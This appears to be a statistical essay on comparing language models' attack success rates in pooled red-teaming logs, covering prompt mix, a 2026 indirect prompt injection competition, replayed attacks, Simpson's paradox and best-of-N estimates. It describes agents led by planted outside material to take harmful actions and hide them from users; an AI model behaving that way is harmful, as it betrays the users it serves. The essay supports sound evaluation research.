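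The same prompt may be a strong attack in a January log and a weak one in a July log if the provider has patched it in between. *AI Security Leaderboard* avoids testing public prompts word for word, on the grounds that providers patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks. If most of the pool's data on model A comes from January and most of its data on model B from July, the analyst needs to stratify by date, and may find no period with data on both models.

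Duplicates change the mix by giving one attack the weight of many. They build up within a log when participants resubmit an attack that works, and across logs when several sources draw on the same public dataset. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies are harder. Sixty entries that differ by a few words could reasonably count as 60 attacks or as one, depending on whether the target mix should reflect how often people use an attack or how many distinct attacks exist.

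### Attacks kept because they beat a particular model

The most serious distortion occurs when testers keep an attack because it worked on one of the models being compared. Researchers encountered this problem in ordinary language tests before red teaming became common. To keep benchmarks from becoming too easy, they filtered out questions that existing models could answer. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie and colleagues had people write questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and kept those that a chosen model answered incorrectly. By design, the chosen model got every question in the first round's test set wrong. Phang and colleagues (2021) studied automatic filtering of this kind and found that the resulting model rankings could be unstable and depended heavily on which model was used as the filter.

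The same thing happens when testers tune an attack on a model that they also score. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, chose the settings for each attack by trying them on three models. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, was also scored in the benchmark, and the consortium warns that the model's measured vulnerability may be too high as a result. For the next version, the consortium plans to check for such overlaps before testing.

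Anthropic has become stricter about this problem in its system cards. The Sonnet 5 card reports results on 1,130 saved injection attacks from a Gray Swan competition, but calls the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro "not directly comparable" because participants had developed the attacks against those models. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 leaves out every model targeted in the competitions, which also allowed Anthropic to use 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios.

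A model's score depends on the pool even if the model was never a target. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a July 2026 chart in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. The figure was 4.8% on the enlarged pool in the September Fable 5.1 card. The pool may not account for the whole change, because Anthropic had also begun to require outside testers to leave on its blocking classifiers, which pass some requests to an older model. But Anthropic found that this handover did not make the tested models easier to attack, so the new attacks are the more likely cause. Someone who compared one model's score from the July chart with another's from the September card could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

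### The 2026 indirect prompt injection competition

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed shows most of these effects in one dataset. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents built on 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, a user had given the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled one piece of outside material that the agent would read. The attacker could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to trigger. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid the action from the user.

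The organisers removed duplicates, which left 271,588 chats. About 19,600 of these were with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest crude rate (8.5%), and about 12,000 were with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest (0.5%). These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a pilot round.

| Setting | Scenarios | All models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
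| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 16.2% | 1.1% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | under 8.5% | about 0.5% or less |

The two coding figures for individual models follow from the others because the crude rate is a weighted average of the three settings. If two settings are above it, the third must be below it. Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Opus 4.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was also an exception by their own figures.

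Gemini's crude rate is therefore sensitive to the mix of settings. If participants had shifted ten percentage points of their Gemini chats from tool use to computer use, the model's crude rate would have risen by 0.73 points, more than Opus 4.5's entire crude rate. Opus 4.5's crude rate can't exceed 1.1% under any weighting of the three settings. On tool use and computer use, Gemini's rate is about 15 times Opus 4.5's, so the mix of settings does not explain the gap between these two models.

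#### 29 scenarios against 37

Three of the models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta's SecAlign-70B, can't process images, so participants could not attack them in the eight computer-use scenarios. Their rates cover 29 scenarios, while the other models' rates cover up to 37. This difference also affects rates per goal. Dziemian and colleagues state that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed on all 37 behaviours, but DeepSeek could have failed on at most 29.

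The bounds described above show how little we can learn from the log about such a model's rate under the full mix. Kimi K2's crude rate was 4.8%. Suppose its standardised rate over the 29 scenarios it was tested on were the same, and all 37 scenarios had equal weight. The eight untested scenarios would then carry 21.6% of the weight, and Kimi K2's full rate could be anywhere from 3.8% to 25.4%, a range that includes Gemini's 8.5%. Nobody would operate a screen with a model that can't process images, so for most purposes it's better to drop the computer-use scenarios for every model. Dziemian and colleagues note that Gemini would still rank worst without them, but by a much smaller margin.

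GPT-5.1 was added only for the second of the two main waves, so its rate covers fewer scenarios and comes from a period when participants had already had time to develop their methods.

### The replay

For the replay of 2,679 saved attacks, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successes for each pairing of model and scenario, this time including the pilot scenarios. Every model that can process images faced the same attacks, which removes the differences in mix that participants had created. (The other three faced 2,449 attacks.)

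Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst model in the log by a wide margin, did better at 45% than Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51% and Qwen3 VL at 53%. With 2,679 attacks, the standard error of each rate is about one point if the attacks are independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the six-point gap between Gemini and Nova, though it could easily explain the two-point gap between Nova and Qwen.

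The missing computer-use attacks matter less here than in the log because there are only 230 of them. Kimi K2 scored 30% on its 2,449 attacks. If it had also faced those 230 and failed on every one, its score would have been 36%, still well below Gemini's.

#### Where the saved attacks came from

A model's replay score is a weighted average in which the strata are the source models, meaning the models the attacks originally succeeded against. If q_i is the share of the pool that came from source i, and m_ij is the rate at which those attacks succeed on target j, then the score of target j is Σ q_i × m_ij. The score is a standardised rate because the weights are the same for every target, but those weights reflect where participants had succeeded and were not chosen for their relevance.

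The cap of nine evened out the sources somewhat. Gemini had about 28 times as many successes as Opus 4.5 in the log, but only about eight times as many in the pool, 344 against 44. Even so, seven of the more vulnerable models supplied 1,888 of the 2,679 attacks, or 70%. The matrix of sources and targets shows how much that matters:

| Source of the attacks | Number in pool | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other targets |
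| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Opus 4.5's score of 2.5% represents about 67 successful attacks. At least 22 of these were among the 44 attacks sourced from Opus 4.5 itself, and at least 15 more were among the 150 sourced from Sonnet 4.5. These two sources therefore supplied 7% of the pool but over half of the successful attacks on Opus 4.5. If each of the 13 sources had supplied the same number of attacks, the same success rates for each source would have given Opus 4.5 a score of at least 4.8%, about twice as high.

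Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, would have scored zero on a pool of only Qwen's attacks and at least 50% on a pool of only its own. At least one other model scored 44% on Opus 4.5's attacks. That difference is about three attacks and could be chance, but Opus 4.5 would still have lost its lead.

#### Why Gemini's position changed

Dziemian and colleagues kept each model's own attacks in its replay for consistency. This choice puts the models that supplied the most attacks at a disadvantage. Gemini supplied more than any other model, so the choice can't explain why Gemini improved. Removing the models' own attacks would not restore the log's ranking of the models either. Even if all 315 of Nova 1 Premier's attacks had worked on it again, and only half of Gemini's had worked on Gemini, removing them would leave the two models about level at 44%.

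Some of the change probably comes from the mix of settings, since computer use was by far Gemini's worst setting in the log but accounts for only 8.6% of the saved attacks. The cap is another likely cause. Successes on Gemini became more frequent somewhere between its 4,000th and 9,000th chat, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have found an effective strategy then and begun reusing it. The log counts every reuse, but the replay includes at most nine successes per scenario. More basically, the two results can differ and both be correct, because the log measures how easily people find attacks on a model, while the replay measures how the model responds to attacks that someone has already found, often on another model.

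#### Why attacks transfer downwards

In the matrix, attacks that beat robust models usually work on vulnerable ones, but the reverse is rare. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, highlights the same pattern. Gray Swan's summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), concludes that "if an attacker cracks the most robust model, they likely crack everything". That is too strong, because such attacks fail on other models between 19% and 56% of the time, and the conclusion relies on only 44 of them.

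If attacks differ mainly in strength and models mainly in resistance, any attack that gets past the most resistant model will be strong enough for most of the others. This is a simpler explanation than the one the paper suggests, that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Attacks don't work every time even on the model they came from. The Claude and GPT models failed again on at least half of the attacks that had first succeeded against them, so a transfer rate of 44% to 81% is close to what repeating attacks on the same model might give.

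In some settings, though, an attack's success depends on the target model as well as the attack's strength. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that authorise payments, replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models on its middle levels of difficulty. Ten single-turn attacks caused a forbidden payment, each on exactly one model. Of the multi-turn attacks, 73 succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against more than five. When attacks transfer this poorly between models, scores on a pool of saved successful attacks mostly reflect which models the attacks came from. If attacks did not transfer at all, a model's score would be proportional to the number of attacks in the pool that came from it.

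### Does the competition's ordering reflect the models?

Dziemian and colleagues tried to spread participants' attention evenly across models. Each participant saw the models under random code names, listed alphabetically, with the first selected by default, so the default model was effectively random. They also removed exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and scenario, and asked providers to turn off external filters, which would otherwise have protected only some models.

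The paper then argues that the ranking of models by success rate reflects differences between the models rather than in the attackers' effort. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 participants, and the number of participants had no clear relation to the success rate. Successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of chats, and the ranking stayed largely stable as the competition went on.

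Because the models had random code names, participants couldn't avoid Claude models based on reputation. The high rate for Gemini also isn't simply a result of more people attacking it. But participants could still learn which code name was easy to break and return to it. The number of participants per model is also weak evidence of equal effort, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Two models could each have had 150 attackers, with most of the skilled ones spending their time on only one model. And we would expect a stable success rate from any stable mix, even if the mix differed between models.

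The duplicate check was also narrow. It compared fingerprints of the exact text, so it missed copies that differed by a single character. Dziemian and colleagues later found 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant, which together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers kept attacks that reused a strategy because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

Apart from prompt mix, the models also differed in whether they used extended reasoning. The organisers turned it off for most models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. In the replay, Kimi K2 scored 30% with reasoning and 35% without, so the setting may have helped these three.

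The evidence for the top of the ranking is strong. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in both the log and the replay, and its log rate stays at or below 1.1% however the settings are weighted. The Claude models as a group also did best in the replay, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models, even though the pool included hundreds of attacks that had already succeeded against them. The evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least safe of the 13 models is much weaker, because that result depends on whether one counts participants' attempts or replays their successful attacks.

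Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use, partly because effort was uneven. The organisers shared the complete records with UK AISI and CAISI. An analyst with access to them could determine more of the models' ordering by giving equal weight to each of the 29 scenarios that all the models share (fewer for GPT-5.1), then repeating the comparison for each pair of models using only the chats of participants who attacked both.

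## Simpson's paradox in pooled logs

A difference in prompt mix usually makes the gap between two models look larger or smaller than it is. In the extreme case, one model does better on every kind of attack in the log and still has the worse crude rate. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects about half a century earlier.

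The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an exact definition under the name "association reversal". Applied to a log, with r_Ak for model A's success rate in stratum k and R_A for its crude rate, the paradox occurs when

r_Ak ≥ r_Bk in every stratum k, but R_A ≤ R_B,

and at least one of these inequalities is strict. If all of them are strict, the reversal is full: A is worse in every stratum and looks better in total.

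Ordinary confounding changes the size of a gap but not its direction. In the earlier example with invented shares of tree search and persuasion, the crude gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 was much too small but in the right direction.

Interaction means that the size or direction of a difference varies between strata, as when Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in coding and worse in tool use. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, jailbreaks raised the overall rate of unsafe responses but lowered it for one hazard category, sexual content, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Simpson's paradox requires every category to move against the total, so this result is not an example of it.

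People also use the name "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), a study of whether training a model against one bias makes others worse, invokes the paradox because an average over all contexts hid a deterioration in ambiguous ones. This is a good reason to distrust the average, but Simpson's paradox requires the overall trend to reverse in every kind of context.

### A worked example

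In the following invented log, testers made 1,000 attempts on each of two models, using direct requests (asking for the harmful thing outright) and attacks by experts.

| Attack type | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct requests | 27 of 900 (3%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Expert attacks | 40 of 100 (40%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Total | 67 of 1,000 (6.7%) | 272 of 1,000 (27.2%) |

B is safer against both kinds of attack, but its crude rate is four times as high as A's because experts made 90% of the attempts against B and only 10% of those against A. Kitagawa's decomposition splits the crude gap (A minus B) of −20.5 points into +5.5 points from the difference in rates and −26 points from the difference in the mix of attempts.

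Medical statisticians often compare groups by an odds ratio, and many analyses of logs do the same. The odds of success are successes divided by failures, so the crude odds ratio of A to B is

(67/933) ÷ (272/728) = 0.072 ÷ 0.374 = 0.19.

A ratio below 1 makes A look safer. To compare the models within strata and then combine the results, an analyst can use the estimator that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959. In stratum k, let a and b be A's successes and failures, c and d B's successes and failures, and n the total number of attempts. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

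Σ (a × d / n) ÷ Σ (b × c / n), with both sums over all strata.

| Stratum | a × d / n | b × c / n | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct requests | 27 × 98 / 1,000 = 2.646 | 873 × 2 / 1,000 = 1.746 | 1.52 |
| Expert attacks | 40 × 630 / 1,000 = 25.2 | 60 × 270 / 1,000 = 16.2 | 1.56 |
| Sum | 27.846 | 17.946 | 1.55 |

The result, 1.55, is an average of the two stratum ratios, each weighted by its stratum's b × c / n. Expert attacks get 90% of the weight. A single combined ratio makes sense here because the two ratios are almost the same. If they were 0.5 and 3, the average would hide the fact that each model did better than the other in one stratum.

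The adjusted comparison is also much less certain than the crude one. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.55 runs from about 1.03 to 2.34, so it barely excludes 1. Among direct requests, a single attempt decides the reversal. If B had failed three times out of 100 instead of twice, the two models would have tied at 3%. Reversals come from an uneven mix of attempts across the models, which also often leaves some strata with few attempts on one of them.

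### When a reversal is possible

Let e_A and e_B be the shares of expert attacks in the two models' logs, and keep the success rates from the example. The crude rates in percent are then 3 + 37e_A for A and 2 + 28e_B for B. A looks safer whenever

1 + 37e_A < 28e_B.

With e_A at 10%, as in the example, the ranking flips once B's expert share passes about 17%. The inequality can't hold if the two expert shares are equal. It also can't hold if more than 73% of A's attempts come from experts, because A's crude rate is then above 30%, the highest B's can be.

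In general, a reversal requires the mix of attacks to differ between the models and the success rate to differ between strata. The models' ranges of stratum rates must also overlap, because if A's lowest rate is above B's highest, no mix can make A look safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a 1991 proof, notes that some mix will produce a reversal whenever the ranges overlap. Even then, the actual difference in mix must affect the pooled gap more than the difference in rates does.

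Simpson's paradox cannot arise when every model receives the same attacks in the same numbers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods with the same 50 requests on each of three models, so pooling the results could not reverse an order of the methods that held on every model. The rankings did change with the judge and the number of attempts, but those factors change what counts as a success and how many chances an attacker gets, not how the results are pooled.

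The encyclopedia reports simulations in which fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. Reversals are probably more common in pooled logs, where the mix of attacks each model faces is not random. If organisers send their best attackers to the models that have resisted everyone else, the safest models will face the strongest attacks, which is the pattern required for a reversal.

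It is also easy to diagnose Simpson's paradox where it doesn't exist. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked several language models, now old, about research grants in the Netherlands, where men had a higher success rate than women. The models attributed the gap to either gender bias or Simpson's paradox. But women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, so the mix of applications could not have produced a reversal, and the differences within disciplines were compatible with chance. In red-teaming logs, tabulating the mix of attempts for each model takes a few minutes and rules out many suspected cases.

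### Kidney stones and added-up trials

A classic real example is a 1986 comparison of two kidney stone treatments, open surgery and a less invasive procedure through a small puncture, with 350 patients on each. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) describes how the conclusion reversed once the analysis included stone size. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) reprints the counts, in which success is the desired outcome.

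| Stones | Open surgery | Less invasive procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of the open-surgery group had them, compared with under a quarter of the other group.

That was a single set of patients whose doctors chose the treatment. Pooled red-teaming logs are closer to a set of medical trials, each of which may be perfectly fair. Altman and Deeks (2002), in *Meta-analysis, Simpson's paradox, and the number needed to treat*, discuss what happens when someone adds up the totals of such trials as if they were one large trial. They were joining a dispute about ten trials in which nurses helped people stop smoking. Defenders of adding up had split the trials by setting:

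| Setting | Quit with nursing help | Quit in control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital, 7 trials | 435 of 1,367 (31.8%) | 318 of 1,295 (24.6%) |
| Primary care, 3 trials | 111 of 2,453 (4.5%) | 41 of 1,006 (4.1%) |
| All | 546 of 3,820 (14.3%) | 359 of 2,301 (15.6%) |

Smokers given nursing help quit at a higher rate than controls in both settings, but at a lower rate when the settings were pooled. This happened because people in primary care rarely quit smoking, and they made up 64% of the nursing group but only 44% of the controls. The small difference in primary care could easily be chance, and Altman and Deeks point out that one of the three trials there was in patients with heart problems and didn't belong in that group. The reversal remains without that trial, with 14.4% quitting in the nursing group and 15.2% among controls.

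Adding totals across trials can also overstate or understate an effect without reversing it. Altman and Deeks describe two trials of nicotine gum that each showed a benefit of 6 percentage points, but adding their totals gives 3.3 points. Across all 51 trials, adding totals gives 8.1 points, whereas the Mantel-Haenszel method gives 6.1. They recommend never using added totals for a substantive analysis, even though the answer is often about right, because a method that compares groups within each trial is always available.

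The best-known dispute of this kind concerns rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. A meta-analysis (a statistical combination of separate studies) of 42 trials found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, added up the counts from the same trials and got the opposite result: 86 heart attacks among 15,556 patients on the drug (0.55%) and 72 among 12,277 controls (0.59%), an odds ratio of 0.94. Many of the trials with the largest share of patients on the drug were short, so few of their patients had a heart attack during the trial.

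Rücker and Schumacher call this a milder form of the paradox, since the individual trials didn't all point the same way. The case doesn't settle whether the drug is harmful. Reanalyses mostly gave smaller increases that weren't statistically significant, and Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warn that results based on so few events can vary substantially with the method. But the case does show that adding up results across trials can mislead even when each trial assigned its patients at random. A standard check for disagreement between trials would not have revealed the problem, because the drug's effect showed no statistical sign of varying. The trials differed in baseline risk and in how they divided patients between the groups.

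Rücker and Schumacher also looked for Simpson's paradox in 157 other meta-analyses. Adding up the raw counts reversed the direction of the effect in nine of them, and none of those nine effects was close to statistically significant. The paradox is therefore uncommon in medicine, but most medical trials aim for groups of equal size, and pooled logs have no similar balance. A bounty may have ten times as many attempts on its sponsor's newest model as on any other, and a research paper may leave that model out. Any stratified comparison of pooled logs should therefore include the source as one of its strata. Meta-analysts usually then combine the results from each source, weighting each by its precision.

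### Why the table can't settle the choice

The stratified figures have been the right ones so far, but they aren't always. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that no statistical test applied to the table can identify which figures to use, because the answer depends on how the data arose. Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, builds on an example by Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick, who gave the same numbers two different stories. When the strata were men and women, it made sense to base advice on the stratified figures. When the strata were tall and short plants, and height depended on the variety, it made sense to use the combined figures.

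The same applies to the invented log if its counts stay the same but the strata are short and long conversations, and the organisers assigned attackers to models at random. A ended 900 of its 1,000 conversations quickly, while B kept talking in 900 of its own. The crude rates are then correct. Equally good attackers succeeded 27.2% of the time against B and only 6.7% of the time against A, so B is less safe, partly because it keeps talking.

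Pearl's rule for telling these situations apart is called the back-door criterion. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the cause of interest is the choice of model, and the outcome is whether the attack succeeds. A variable is suitable for stratifying if it meets two conditions:

1. It is not an effect of the model, directly or through other variables.
2. It blocks every path between model and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the model. These "back-door" paths carry associations that the model did not cause, such as a skilled team choosing to test B and also succeeding more often.

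Suppose a set of variables Z meets both conditions. Then the success rate that model A would have if everyone in the log attacked it is the sum of P(success | A, z) × P(z) over all values z of Z. This is model A's success rate standardised to the mix of Z values in the whole log.

Pearl explains why the reversal seems impossible. If swapping one model for another doesn't change the proportions of the strata, a swap that raises the success rate in every stratum must raise it overall. People apply this valid rule to crude rates, where the proportions differ between the models.

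#### Attack type

If each tester chooses between a direct request and an expert attack before seeing any reply, the model's behaviour doesn't affect the attack type. Attack type lies on a back-door path, because the decision to send experts to B determined both the model and the attack. The analyst should therefore stratify by attack type and conclude that B is safer.

Stratifying by attack type works only if the attack is fixed in advance. If an automated search moves on to stronger attacks when the model refuses, the final attack type depends partly on the model. In that case, it is better to stratify by the testing procedure that the attempt started with.

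An attacker who can see a model's name may use a stronger attack because the model has a reputation for safety. The name then influences the attack, so the attack fails Pearl's first condition. But if a buyer wants to know how two models respond to the same attack, rather than the total effect of the name, the analyst still has to hold the attack fixed, ideally by assigning attacks to models at random.

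#### Conversation length

Conversation length fails the first condition when it depends on the model's replies. Stratifying by length would then remove part of the difference the analyst wants to measure, and it can also introduce bias. A ends most conversations early, so its few long ones may involve unusually skilled attackers, whereas almost anyone can have a long conversation with B. Comparing only long conversations would then compare A's best attackers with B's average ones, which could explain why A has the higher rate in long conversations.

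A company that plans to end conversations after five turns has a reason to care about conversation length, but it should run the test with that limit. The short conversations in an unlimited log are a selected group, and the attackers might have behaved differently if they had known about a limit.

#### Strata defined by success

The worst strata are those that depend on the outcome. Splitting a log into successful and failed attempts is useless, since both models would have an attack success rate of 100% in one stratum and 0% in the other. Counting only the chats that participants submitted for judging is a less obvious version of this mistake, because submission depends partly on the outcome.

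Suppose randomly assigned attackers have 1,000 chats with each of two models, C and D. C often sounds as if it is complying, so they submit 400 of its chats, 100 of which are real successes. D rarely sounds that way, so they submit only 100 of its chats, 50 of which are real successes. Among submitted chats, D looks twice as bad, with a success rate of 50% against 25% for C. Nobody judged the other chats, so both models score zero on them. But across all chats, attackers succeeded in 10% of those with C and 5% of those with D. The chance that a chat is submitted depends on both the model and the result, so comparing only submitted chats distorts the relationship between model and result.

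### Objections to Pearl's rule

A reply to Pearl, also titled *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), objects that the pooled and stratified figures can both be right, depending on context. This is true of logs. A security team that has to review every successful attack in the invented log needs the crude counts, 272 for B and 67 for A, whatever caused the difference. But this doesn't really conflict with Pearl's rule, which applies only to someone who wants to know the effect of changing the model. People nearly always mean "B is less safe than A" as a claim about that effect, or at least take it as one.

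Fenton, Neil and Constantinou (2015), in *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials*, reject Pearl's description of the paradox as "resolved". They construct a trial in which a drug does better overall, among men and among women, but does worse in all four groups when the patients are also split by age. They conclude that an unrecorded variable could always overturn the result, however many variables the analyst has included.

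This is arithmetically correct, but it is a weak criticism of randomised trials. In their first example, which they describe as randomised, 300 of the 400 men receive the drug. If 400 of 800 people receive it at random, the expected number of men who get it is 200, with a standard deviation of about seven, so chance would essentially never produce 300. The objection is much stronger for red-teaming logs in which people chose their own targets, because skilled attackers may concentrate on one model and the log may not record skill. Pearl accepts that the recorded variables are sometimes insufficient, in which case neither the pooled nor the stratified figures are correct.

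### Odds ratios that change without confounding

An analyst might try to detect confounding by checking whether the odds ratio changes after stratification. This doesn't work, because an odds ratio can change even when both models faced exactly the same mix. Here is another invented log, in which half of each model's attempts are direct and half come from experts:

| Attack type | Model E | Model F | Difference | Odds ratio |
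| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct requests | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 9.0 |
| Expert attacks | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 9.0 |
| All | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The difference in rates is 40 points throughout, as one would expect without confounding, but the odds ratio is 9 in both strata and 5.4 overall. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. It occurs because odds are not proportional to probabilities. A rate of 50% means odds of 1 and a rate of 90% means odds of 9, but their average rate, 70%, means odds of 2.3, not 5, the average of the two odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example by Sander Greenland in which pooling halves an odds ratio that is identical in every stratum.

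The example of A and B also shows a little of this effect. If both models had faced half direct requests and half expert attacks, their rates would be 21.5% and 16%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.44. That is lower than the ratio in either stratum (1.52 and 1.56), even though both models now face the same mix. So confounding explains nearly all, but not all, of the change from 0.19 to 1.55 after stratification.

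The odds ratio is 9 within a single kind of attack and 5.4 over the whole mix, and both figures are correct. If one source reports an odds ratio adjusted for attack type and another reports an unadjusted one from a balanced test, the two can therefore disagree without any real difference between the sources. Differences in standardised rates avoid this problem. It also nearly disappears when attacks rarely succeed, because the odds are then almost equal to the success rate. At a success rate of 2%, for example, the odds are 2.04%.

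### Real red-teaming logs

There seems to be no well-documented case of a full reversal between two models in a real red-teaming log. This is only weak evidence that such reversals are rare, because few people have looked for them and few sources publish counts by both model and attack type.

One large log, released with *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), comes close to the right kind of data. It contains 279,000 attacks from a public game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. The game has several levels with different defences, three versions of the model's task, and three underlying models. To find out which categories of attack worked best, Pfister and colleagues drew a causal diagram and adjusted for the model and level separately within each task, much as Pearl recommends. They declined to compare the raw success rates because the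 model, level and task all confound them.

Pfister and colleagues' results show an interaction between model and level. In the general version of the task, GPT-4 held out in 43% of sessions at one level and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 52%. At another level, GPT-4 held out in 93% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 82%. (They describe GPT-3.5 Turbo as the least effective model with every defence, which these figures contradict.) Neither model is better at every level, so pooling the levels can't produce a full Simpson's reversal between them. A pooled ranking would still depend on how many sessions each model had at each level.

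Other logs have too little overlap to check for Simpson's paradox. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) analyses 15,960 attack runs against agents and compares two routes of attack, through an online service's response and through a local file. The crude rates of unsafe actions are almost equal, at 57.9% and 56.5%. But only one attack method used both routes, in 195 tasks for services and 12 for files, so any comparison that holds the method fixed relies on those 12. With the method held fixed, either route could have a much higher rate of unsafe actions than the other. The paper warns that its adjusted odds ratio is based on limited data.

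## Unequal numbers of attempts and unequal judges

If two logs contain the same harmful requests, attacked in the same way and in the same proportions, neither prompt mix nor Simpson's paradox can distort a comparison between the models. The comparison can still be misleading if attackers had more tries at one model, or if different judges decided what counted as a success. Even with equal tries and a single judge, the ranking may depend on the number of tries, and the judge may make more mistakes on one model than on the other.

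### How a success rate grows with attempts

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1%, this is 63% for 100 attempts.

Suppose Model A always complies with 10% of the requests and never with the rest, while Model B complies with each request on 2% of attempts.

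| Attempts per request | ASR of model A | ASR of model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 10% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |

Model A looks worse through the fifth attempt, and model B looks worse from the sixth on, so the safer choice depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. A company that bans users after one suspicious request should prefer B, and one that expects attackers to run scripts overnight should prefer A.

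Real models fall between these two patterns. If θ is the probability that a single attempt at a given request succeeds, ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^N over all requests. For a given one-attempt rate p, this average is highest when θ is the same for every request, as with B, and lowest when each request either always or never works, as with A. So ASR@N lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model with a one-attempt rate of 2% could have an ASR@100 anywhere from 2% to 87%. Narrowing that range requires information about how θ varies between requests.

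An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how much this variation matters. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models, 49 times under each of 49 settings. Some settings had a higher temperature, which makes output more random. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

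If two logs allowed different numbers of attempts, the analyst can often cut the longer one down. For a request with n attempts and c successes, the chance that N attempts picked at random include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, for example, the chance of a success within ten is 19%. The average over all requests estimates ASR@10, which the analyst can compare with a log that allowed ten attempts. This requires a fixed number of attempts that didn't build on each other. If attackers stopped at their first success, the analyst should instead count the requests they had broken by attempt N.

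### Predicting the rate at more attempts

Going in the other direction, from few attempts to many, requires a model of how θ varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose one called SABER. It works in three steps:

1. Try each request n times and count the successes.
2. Assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here called a and b. The counts then follow a beta-binomial distribution. Find the a and b that make the observed counts most likely.
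3. Average (1 − θ)^N over the fitted distribution to get the share of requests that survive N attempts.

For large N, the result is approximately

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the share of surviving requests by 10^(−a). With a = 0.37 that factor is 0.43, and with a = 0.81 it is 0.15, so a larger a means that the ASR approaches 100% faster. (The paper also states the opposite at one point, which contradicts its own formula.)

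The version that predicted best starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only a:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

If attackers break 75% of requests within 100 attempts and a is 0.37, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.25 × 0.43, or 89%.

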